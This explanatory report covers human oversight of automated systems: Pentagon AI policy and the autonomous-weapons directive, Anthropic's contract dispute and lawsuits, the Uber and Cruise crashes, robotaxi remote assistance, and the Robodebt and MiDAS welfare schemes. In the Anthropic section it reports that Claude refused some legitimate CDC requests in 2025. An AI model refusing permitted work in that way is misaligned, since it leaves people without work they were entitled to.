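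GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department. It did not choose them at random, so their answers can show that a problem exists and how officials explain it, but not how common it is elsewhere. The respondents were also describing their own work, which people tend to judge favorably.

Some of these weaknesses predate the 2025 cuts. In November 2024 the DoD Office of Inspector General found that the AI office was late with its plan for carrying out the department's AI strategy, and that other offices weren't sure what it was responsible for. GAO had earlier asked for a timeline for identifying who in the department works on AI. In August 2024 the Pentagon promised to label those jobs by September 2026 but said it needed more money to finish. A year later it had not updated GAO. GAO has now suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to act on GAO's earlier advice.

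The office has also moved down the hierarchy. Until August 2025 the AI officer reported to the deputy defence secretary, who then made the office report to the under secretary for research and engineering to "accelerate capability delivery". Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls this an effective demotion. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the office's predecessor, thought the move signalled to the armed forces that AI wasn't a priority. Supporters thought it would get AI from the laboratory to the battlefield faster.

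The people who write the responsible AI guidance now work for the official in charge of developing new technology quickly. For oversight, that matters more than the speed both sides were arguing about. The *Columbia* board wanted NASA to end a very similar arrangement.

### A new meaning for "responsible AI"

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth issued an AI strategy with a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". According to GAO, the strategy describes responsible AI as using models free from suppliers' usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. It also makes a model's "objectivity" a main criterion for buying it. Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI services contract.

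Before January, the term mostly meant that a system was trustworthy. Refusing to sell a model for a job the model couldn't do reliably would have fitted that meaning quite well, but under the strategy it counts against the supplier.

The change can reasonably be defended on the grounds that the laws of war still apply to whatever the Pentagon does with a model, and that a commander who uses software from a dozen companies can't easily keep track of a dozen lists of forbidden uses. Hegseth also left the 2020 principles in place. But the 64 tasks had always depended on leaders wanting them done, and the strategy made speed the priority. A later secretary could reverse the strategy with another memo.

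### Who approves an autonomous weapon

Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023, sets the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. It doesn't ban them. Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the directive sorts weapons by what the human operator does:

| Type of weapon | Role of the operator |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects the target or group of targets, which the weapon then engages |
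| Human-supervised autonomous | Watches the weapon select and engage targets, and can stop it |
| Fully autonomous | Activates the weapon, which then needs no further human action to select and engage targets |

Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2018 US white paper calls "appropriate" a flexible term, and the directive doesn't require a person to approve each shot. Tests must show that a weapon works against an enemy who is trying to defeat it, and that it stays within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't stay within those limits, it must end the engagement or get the operator's input before continuing. A weapon whose behaviour changes, for example through machine learning, must be tested again.

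The directive also requires senior officials to approve some weapons before formal development begins and again before they go into use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, must approve the weapon both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also give the first approval, and the under secretary for acquisition the second. The directive exempts most semi-autonomous weapons, supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming attacks, and non-lethal systems such as jammers that affect only equipment.

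As written, the review requirement is fail-closed, because a covered weapon can't go into use without the second approval. However, the deputy defence secretary can waive the review for "urgent military need", which is easy to show during a war. Two of the civilian approvers are also responsible for getting new weapons developed and bought. Emil Michael, the research chief, gives one of the three approvals needed before development and also supervises the responsible AI office.

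The officials who prepare these reviews include the AI officer and the director of the testing office, which lost at least half its staff in 2025. The approvers may therefore be deciding on less evidence than the Pentagon expected when it issued the directive.

American officials said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed senior review. Perhaps nobody had proposed one that did, or perhaps the exemptions covered every proposal. Senior officials still haven't confirmed publicly whether the United States is developing fully autonomous weapons. The defence act for fiscal 2025 requires the secretary of defence to report to the congressional defence committees every year, until the end of 2029, on which such weapons the country has approved and deployed. There seems to be no public case of a review that blocked or delayed a weapon, so outsiders can't tell whether the review requirement has ever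 constrained the Pentagon.

Congress also requires the secretary to tell the defence committees within 30 days about any change to the directive, with the reasons. Under the act for fiscal 2026, the department must also notify Congress of any waiver. The Institute for Law & AI lists the waiver requirement among the act's most notable AI provisions. It should make waivers more embarrassing, much as the surface fleet's rule on notifying a four-star admiral does, but a weapon that receives a waiver can still go into use.

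### The rewrite and the 2027 bills

In June 2026 President Trump directed the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). His memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to rewrite Directive 3000.09. The deadline was early September, but the Pentagon does not seem to have published a new version by early December.

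Revising the policy isn't necessarily a bad idea. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions because people can't agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon. These definitions determine which weapons need senior review. A rewrite could drop that review completely, but a slightly wider exemption could have much the same effect and would attract less attention.

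The Pentagon is also in a hurry to organise its drones, and an internal memo sets deadlines for creating an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is due to begin operating by October 1, 2027. The memo came exactly two months after Hegseth proposed the command, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Officers who have to meet the 2027 date will have good reason to ask for quick approvals.

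Both chambers of Congress responded in their versions of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2027. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, reads both bills as an effort to limit the Pentagon's power over policy. According to Breaking Defense (2026), the Senate committee wanted to put the review into law, with standards for human judgment, testing requirements, prohibited uses and a central record of incidents.

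The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes proposed standards under which operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and the weapon would have to record how it selected targets. These requirements are much more specific than "appropriate" judgment. They would also be hard to meet, because enemy jamming can cut a weapon off from its operator, which is one of the main reasons militaries want full autonomy. A commander who expected jamming might have to leave the weapon behind or ask for an exception.

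The House Armed Services Committee focused on a different gap, which is that Directive 3000.09 covers weapons but not software such as Maven that recommends targets to people. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House plan would require guidelines for AI that influences decisions about using force, including the choice of targets and munitions. Guidelines are weaker than a legal standard because the Pentagon would write them itself. The committee's list of sections places the update to policy on autonomous systems directly after a framework for deploying AI models rapidly.

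The final text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), came out on December 8. It includes standards for autonomous defences against small drones and autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships. Its title on research and testing has no section that puts the directive's review into law, but any compromise on the review would probably be in a later title, where the House had placed its own provision. Neither chamber had voted on the text when it came out, so the review still depended on a policy that the department had been ordered to rewrite.

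A statute would stop a secretary from abolishing the review with a memo but, as with the testing office, it wouldn't guarantee enough staff to do the review well.

### Anthropic's two limits

A supplier's contract terms constrain the Pentagon from outside, because it can't change them on its own. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives a largely undisputed account of what happened when Anthropic tried to keep some of its terms.

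American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic had already loosened its terms for military customers, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. In autumn 2025, during talks about a new platform, the Pentagon asked it to remove all remaining restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but refused to let Claude be used for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

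Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be. The company also believed that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

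Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the concerns understandable. But he said other vendors had never raised them, and that no vendor would have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise he would label the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits.

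Michael had a more practical complaint. He said Anthropic's leaders had suggested at a December meeting that the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception. A commander would not want to depend on a phone call to a company in the middle of an operation. Michael also worried that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, though Amodei told the Pentagon before the deadline that the company had no objection to that use.

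Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, one day before the war with Iran began, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Agencies with little connection to the dispute, including the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, complied within days. In early March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Claude within 180 days.

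### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had used two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts, which reached opposite results.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | August 27, 2026, for Anthropic | September 25, 2026, for the Pentagon, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Law | Section 3252, passed after a 2010 warning about attacks on military systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
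| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
| Reason for the measures, according to the court | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |

The California court found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair process. Officials had justified the designation with a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. In it, he warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war, but the company showed that it can't reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement, even though the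 government was treating Anthropic as a suspected saboteur. The court accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever supplier it likes.

Thayer (2026) criticises the ruling in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Pentagon's position. He argues that the court gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. He says Anthropic may criticise the government or decline its business, but the Pentagon must be able to demand reliability.

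The appeals court was more receptive to that argument, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority didn't doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the 2018 law doesn't require a bad motive. On the point about installed models, it reasoned that Anthropic trains each new version and the Pentagon can't keep using AI systems "trapped in amber", so the company could build its limits into the next one. The judges also accepted that examining every contractor's use of Claude would have been slow and uncertain, and that a "clean break" was reasonable.

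Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate" must mean something deceptive, because it appears in the law beside words such as "sabotage", and that a company openly enforcing its terms isn't being deceptive. She also warned that the supplier that replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between agreeing to the secretary's demands and becoming a national security threat.

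The majority makes a good point about future models, and testing before each installation might not reveal every hidden limit, but the same point applies to any company that trains its own models. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. If that were enough to exclude a supplier, the Pentagon couldn't buy advanced AI from anyone. Anthropic differed from other suppliers because it had said no. That is a good reason to buy from another company, but it is harder to say whether it also justifies barring Anthropic from other firms' defence contracts.

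The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists as still open in November. The company argues that the decision exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Anthropic has received support in court from former service secretaries and retired senior officers, and from employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity.

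### How much a supplier can prevent

Anthropic kept its two limits even though, as it told the appeals court, it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Its dated refusal is evidence that the constraint held under financial pressure. But the limits covered only Claude, and the Pentagon could turn to other companies. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that agreement as "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a competitor's deal.

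Even if the Pentagon had accepted the limits, they would also have been hard to enforce because they existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them and couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do, so it would have depended on the Pentagon's honesty or on someone leaking news of a breach.

A limit trained into the model would be harder to ignore, but it can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem. A military planner would reasonably worry about a similar refusal at a critical moment.

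There is also a democratic objection to letting suppliers set these limits. Voters can't remove Amodei, and a company with different values could use the same power to block a policy that most people support. Anthropic's terms were stricter than the Pentagon's own directive, which permits autonomous weapons after review. The objection would be stronger if the public rules were harder to change, but the official demanding "any lawful use" could also rewrite much of the policy that limits how the department uses AI.

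## Safety drivers and remote staff for self-driving cars

In many American states, companies testing self-driving cars have largely written their own rules. In autumn 2017, Uber cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one without needing any regulator's permission. On March 18, 2018, one of those cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

### From two operators to one

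The fullest account of the crash is NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). According to the report, Uber's test cars originally had two-person crews. The driver watched the road and took over when necessary, while an "event tagger" sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, followed the car's path and noted anything unusual. In September and October 2017, Uber installed tablets that made the notes easier to enter, and it gave both jobs to the driver. Uber told investigators that the change allowed it to increase the number of test cars. With one person in each car, the same staff could cover up to twice as many.

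The event tagger, who had a laptop to look at, might not have seen Herzberg either. But the NTSB thought a second person could have spotted a hazard and reminded the driver to stay on task. A driver with a colleague in the next seat is also less likely to watch television.

Uber had also switched off the Volvos' factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking during tests, because their radar might interfere with its own. Uber's software could brake too, but in an emergency it first waited one second, so that a false alarm wouldn't make the car brake hard. It then braked hard only if this would prevent the collision completely. Otherwise it sounded an alert, slowed the car gradually and relied on the driver to intervene.

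Uber did not reliably check that its safety drivers were watching the road. A camera in each car faced the driver, but supervisors seldom reviewed the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 drivers breaking the rule against using phones. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. Because the checks were rare, there were probably many more violations. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of the driver in the Tempe crash.

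### The final seconds

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched between "vehicle" and "other"; each switch discarded the record of her earlier movement |
| 2.6 | The software classified her as a bicycle, and soon predicted that she would travel along the next lane |
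| 1.5 | It classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned a path around her |
| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle directly in the car's path; steering around her was no longer possible, and the one-second wait began |
| 0.2 | The wait ended, too late to prevent a collision; the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | The driver turned the steering wheel; the car was travelling at 39 mph |

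The driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and prevent the crash. Volvo's simulations suggested that its own braking system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

The software also couldn't predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk unless it had consistently classified and tracked the person. Uber knew that people crossed this way on the route, because it trained its drivers to expect them, and its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

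The NTSB found that the crash was probably caused by the driver's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone. It said Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and a lack of measures against complacency. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs as contributing factors.

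The driver's inattention was the immediate cause, but it was also predictable. The NTSB notes that people are very poor at watching an automated system for failures, and that they get worse at it as the system gets better. A design that depends on one person staying alert for hours needs a way to check that the person is paying attention.

Uber stopped testing the day after the crash. When it resumed in December 2018, it put a second person back in each car, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second wait. A new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also created a separate safety department and limited drivers to four hours behind the wheel per shift. So Uber could provide these protections, though by then it was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph.

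### What the states required

Arizona had no application process that could have stopped Uber from removing the second operator. A 2015 order from the governor allowed automated cars on the road if someone inside or outside the car could direct it when necessary. In March 2018 a second order required companies testing without anyone in the car to submit a written statement that they met a few conditions, but the state had no process for checking whether the statements were true. Uber always had a driver in the car, so it didn't have to submit a statement. Uber had already stopped its tests when the governor suspended them eight days after the crash. In late 2019 other companies could still test in Arizona the way Uber had.

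Pennsylvania responded to the crash with guidance that asked for either a second operator or enhanced training for a single one in tests above 25 mph. Applying for a permit was voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state applied, and all used two operators. Companies apparently valued the state's approval enough to accept its conditions, but a company that is short of money or in a hurry may not.

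California has required permits for testing since 2014. A company testing with a driver had to train its drivers, make sure they were driving or actively monitoring the car, and report crashes. It needed another permit to test without a driver, and another to offer rides to the public. The NTSB's list of conditions for testing with a driver doesn't include a second operator, so California might not have stopped Uber's staffing change either, but it could suspend permits.

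### The suspension of Cruise

California used that power in October 2023 against Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. On October 2, another vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw the person into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over the pedestrian before stopping. It then tried to pull over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet at up to 7 mph.

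According to California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), Cruise met with officials from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day and showed them a video that ended when the car first stopped. Cruise did not tell them that the car had moved again. The DMV learned about the second movement from another government agency, asked for the rest of the footage, and received it on October 13. CBS News reported that Cruise said it had shared information with regulators, including video, but this doesn't answer the complaint that the most important part was missing.

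On October 24 the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public service. It said the cars weren't safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could ask for a hearing, but the suspension would stay in force while it waited. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) explains that suspensions have no set length. Cruise had to show that it had corrected the problems. Days later Cruise grounded its driverless cars everywhere, according to *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles* (Hull and Welch, 2023).

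The constraint held, because a company in a competitive business had to stop its service at once. But the suspension came 22 days after the crash, and might have come later if the other agency hadn't mentioned the second movement. The power to suspend a company for misrepresentation partly makes up for the regulator's dependence on company data, because a company can lose its permit for hiding a fault, even if the fault alone would not have led to that.

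### California's rules in 2026

On April 28, 2026, the California DMV completed what the California Assembly Transportation Committee (2026) calls the most significant update to its autonomous vehicle rules since 2018. The DMV can now restrict a company's fleet size or where, how fast and in what weather its vehicles operate (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). Officials may be more willing to use these limits than a full suspension because the limits cause less disruption. Robotaxi companies must also meet separate requirements from the state's Public Utilities Commission, which the update did not change (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026).

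The rules distinguish two kinds of remote worker. A *remote driver* steers, brakes or accelerates the car from elsewhere. A *remote assistant* gives it information or advice, such as which way to go around a blocked lane, while the software keeps driving. The DMV originally proposed requiring a permit for both. The final rule requires a permit only for remote drivers, while assistants need a valid driver's licence, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that the DMV also changed its definitions of both jobs after companies objected that the proposal didn't match industry standards. The requirements for remote staff apply to commercial services as well as tests.

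California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), the January draft of the testing rules, requires a company to describe how it assigns requests for help and how it works out the number of assistants it needs at a given time. The draft sets no minimum number of assistants and no maximum number of cars per assistant. It also requires companies to explain how they will prevent fatigue among remote drivers, but its section on assistants has no such requirement, even though an assistant who answers requests from dozens of cars could also get tired.

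### How many cars one person can help

Waymo, which runs the robotaxi service with the best published figures, had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per assistant, though some cars would have been parked or charging. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) also reports more than 400,000 rides a week. With 70 assistants always on duty, staff work 11,760 hours a week, or less than two minutes per ride.

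These figures make it very unlikely that people are secretly driving the cars, but they don't show whether 70 assistants are enough. That depends on how often cars request help and how long each request takes. In early 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often their remote staff intervene, and all seven refused to say, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

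Most of the companies disclosed the delay in the connection between the car and the remote assistant. Average one-way delays ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds. Waymo's was 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for staff overseas, who make up half of its assistants. May Mobility reported a worst case of 500 milliseconds. A car travelling at 25 mph covers about 9 feet in 250 milliseconds, so the delay matters a great deal if someone is steering remotely, but less if the car has stopped and needs advice.

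The time a request waits for a free assistant matters more for oversight than the connection delay, and the connection figures don't include it. If 70 assistants each took 30 seconds per request, together they could answer 140 requests a minute. If 1,000 cars requested help at once, the last would wait about seven minutes. A widespread power cut could plausibly cause such a surge by turning off traffic lights. *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Waymo cars blocked intersections during a blackout in San Francisco, but the blockages alone don't show that there were too few assistants.

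A remote assistant who answers quickly can still be wrong, and counting assistants or timing their responses wouldn't catch the error. Every company told Markey that its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but his office cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from an assistant and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out.

### When remote staff are short

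California's new rules don't automatically reduce a company's fleet when it has too few remote assistants. The DMV could order a reduction under its new power, but it would first have to learn about the shortage and judge that public safety required action. Companies must now report immobilised vehicles, which may help the DMV notice a shortage, since those vehicles are likely to include cars that waited too long for advice. ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* reports that companies must also answer calls from police and other first responders within 30 seconds. That standard is easy to check, but it doesn't cover requests from the cars. There is no federal standard for remote assistance.

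China came closer to tying the number of cars on the road to the number of staff overseeing them. Its regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars, according to Human Progress (2026), a website enthusiastic about new technology. Under that ratio, Waymo would have needed 1,000 people on duty to run all 3,000 of its cars at once, and each absence would have meant three fewer cars on the road. But the ratio also reflected worries about taxi drivers' jobs, so it may have been stricter than safety required. The regulators have since loosened it.

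The cars' own design provides some protection. Several companies told Markey that their cars often pull over or stop if they can't reach an assistant in time. This fail-closed behavior is usually sensible for a single car, but hundreds of cars stopping at once can block ambulances and fire engines. The company therefore needs to reduce the number of cars on the road before its staff fall behind, much as air traffic managers delay departures when there are too few controllers.

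A limit based on waiting time would probably work better than a fixed ratio of remote assistants to cars. For example, a rule could require a company to withdraw cars whenever more than 5% of their requests for help had waited over 30 seconds. The company could then use fewer assistants as its software improved, but it couldn't add cars faster than its staff could handle the requests. Companies could reasonably reply that if their cars are safer than human drivers, withdrawing them would push passengers into more dangerous cars.

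A company could also meet the limit on waiting times by changing its software so that cars request help less often, even when they need it. California's old rules created a similar incentive by requiring companies testing with a driver to report how often the automated system disengaged. Critics warned that a company could improve its figures by letting the system continue in riskier situations. The DMV has now replaced those reports with data on system failures that affect driving. To enforce the limit, it would also need the figures that all seven companies refused to give Markey.

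## Human review in automated government decisions

In two government schemes of the 2010s, the expected savings depended on removing most of the people who had checked individual cases. Under Australia's scheme, known as Robodebt, the government told hundreds of thousands of benefit recipients to repay money it couldn't show they owed. Michigan used a system called MiDAS and wrongly accused tens of thousands of unemployed people of fraud. Both schemes used fairly simple software, but deploying an AI system can remove the same human check.

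### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Australian law bases benefits on what a person actually earns each fortnight, but the tax office had only the totals employers reported, often for a whole tax year. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, examined how the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, used those totals to calculate debts. The department's computers divided each total evenly among the fortnights it covered and compared the result with what the person had reported.

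In an invented example with a simplified rule, a benefit of A$500 a fortnight falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 in that fortnight. A student earns nothing from July to December and receives the full benefit. From January to June the student earns A$1,600 a fortnight and claims no benefit. The employer reports A$20,800 for the year, which averages A$800 over 26 fortnights. The system applies this average to each fortnight on benefits and calculates that the student should have received only A$150. Although the student owes nothing, the system calculates an overpayment of A$350 for each of 13 fortnights, or A$4,550, and a 10% penalty brings the bill to A$5,005.

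This error was predictable. As The Conversation points out, averaging suits people with steady pay, but many people on benefits have irregular work, and students' academic year doesn't match the tax year.

For years before Robodebt, the department compared its records with the tax office's and treated a mismatch only as a reason to look more closely. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacting the person and, if necessary, making the employer give exact pay dates. According to the Royal Commission's overview, Robodebt dropped these steps and left recipients to prove the figure wrong, for periods up to five years earlier. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months.

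By late 2016 the department was sending 20,000 notices a week, as many as its officers had previously reviewed in a year. It left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of people made contact, so officials could have expected the computer to average most people's income without hearing from them. By January 27, 2017, 76% of the people in the online scheme (99,404 recipients) had debts based on averaging.

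The government expected the package containing Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from Robodebt, and later extended the scheme to more years of data. AAP's summary of the Commission's report puts the eventual savings target at A$4.7 billion, the savings achieved at A$406 million and the cost at A$971 million. The scheme therefore lost A$565 million before compensation, partly because officers had already reviewed the most promising files, so the remaining mismatches probably involved much less money. The online system also worked so badly that the department had to hire many temporary staff to handle enquiries.

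### Five years of legal warnings

Before the scheme began, government lawyers doubted that averaging was legal. The table lists the main warnings in the Commission's account and how officials responded.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which set benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law | Officials told ministers in February 2015 that the law would have to change, but the proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging and said no new law was needed |
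| From 2017 | Members of an appeals tribunal cancelled debts because averaging alone couldn't prove them | Human Services corrected those cases and otherwise ignored the decisions, which the tribunal didn't publish |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft advice said that averaging tax office data wasn't permissible | Social Services never had the advice finalised and didn't act on it |
| March 2019 | Government solicitors said averaging had no legal basis in the case of a woman who had gone to court | Human Services chose to recalculate her debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling, but also sought advice from the Solicitor-General |
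| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaged income couldn't prove a debt without further evidence | The government settled a second court case and in November stopped raising debts on averaging alone |

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, might have stopped Robodebt much earlier. But the Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the scheme's rules reflected the law, and ministers used that report to defend the scheme for two more years. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation, and that another official had misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015. It cleared four other people. It referred nobody for prosecution, because some of the key admissions couldn't be used in a criminal court.

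The scheme ended about five years after the first legal warning and a little over three years after its full launch. The law had always required evidence of fortnightly income, but this requirement was enforced only after individual recipients sued the government. The government then refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled A$1.751 billion in debts. In June 2026 a judge approved a further A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026), which puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

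Several of the 57 recommendations made by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme would make legal warnings harder to conceal. Budget proposals would have to state whether they need a change in the law and include any legal advice on the question. Departments would have three months to finalise draft advice or record why they hadn't. The tribunal's replacement would publish important first-level decisions. The Royal Commission also asked the government to consider giving a body the power to audit automated decisions. The National Anti-Corruption Commission says the government has carried out the recommendations on budget proposals and on dealing with the Ombudsman. These changes should help the next lawyer who objects, but the department would still have to act on the objection.

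### MiDAS

Michigan automated its unemployment insurance after the 2008 recession, when its unemployment agency was deep in debt to the federal government. State auditors had also found that the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). In 2012 the agency laid off 400 full- and part-time staff, a third of its workforce, according to Bridge Magazine. The automated system, MiDAS, cost $47 million and began operating in October 2013.

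The agency recorded 7,164 fraud cases in 2013. The number more than tripled to 23,385 in 2014, the first full year of MiDAS, and reached 25,472 in 2015. The computer could treat a disagreement between a worker and an employer about dates or pay as fraud, even without evidence of intent to deceive. It reopened claims from as far back as 2007 and often posted its questions to online accounts that people had stopped checking. Many learned of the accusation only when the state took part of their wages or tax refund. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that a data import fault also often left the system without all the information it needed.

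MiDAS also averaged income. Kevin Grifka, an electrician, earned $9,407.13 early in one 13-week quarter and nothing after his employer laid him off. According to a lawsuit, the computer spread this pay over the whole quarter (about $724 a week), so he appeared to have been working while he claimed benefits. Anyone who had looked at his file could easily have seen the mistake, according to the lawsuit.

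People accused of fraud had to repay the disputed benefits plus a penalty of four times that amount, so someone accused of fraudulently collecting $10,000 owed $50,000 plus interest. Kohl reports in *Automated Stategraft* that the state's fund for penalties and interest grew from $3 million to more than $69 million in about a year. The state gained from MiDAS's mistakes, at least until people challenged them, though this doesn't prove that anyone kept the system running for the money.

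Steve Gray, a law professor who represented claimants, says agency staff told him in 2014 that they had raised the problem internally without success. In 2015 Gray and a colleague complained to the US Department of Labor, and claimants sued. The agency stopped automatic fraud decisions that August, after 22 months and much bad publicity. A settlement in February 2017 made the change binding, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). In January 2024, more than ten years after MiDAS began, a court approved $20 million in compensation for about 3,000 people.

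Collections continued after the software was stopped. In January 2017, a federal judge ordered the state to suspend them within 45 days, but weeks later it was still taking about $200 a week from one car worker's pay. Kohl reports that the agency kept pursuing people who had missed the 30-day appeal deadline, even if the notice had gone to an old address and never reached them.

### How often MiDAS was wrong

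Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the first official check found 93% of the fraud findings it examined to be wrong. People often quote that figure for the whole system, but the check covered only some of the cases. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives results for all 62,784 cases that people hadn't appealed:

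| Who made the original finding | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, followed by an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Together these give an error rate of about 70%. In most of the reversed cases, the agency said, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to cheat. The state may have been right to ask for that money back, but not to add the penalty.

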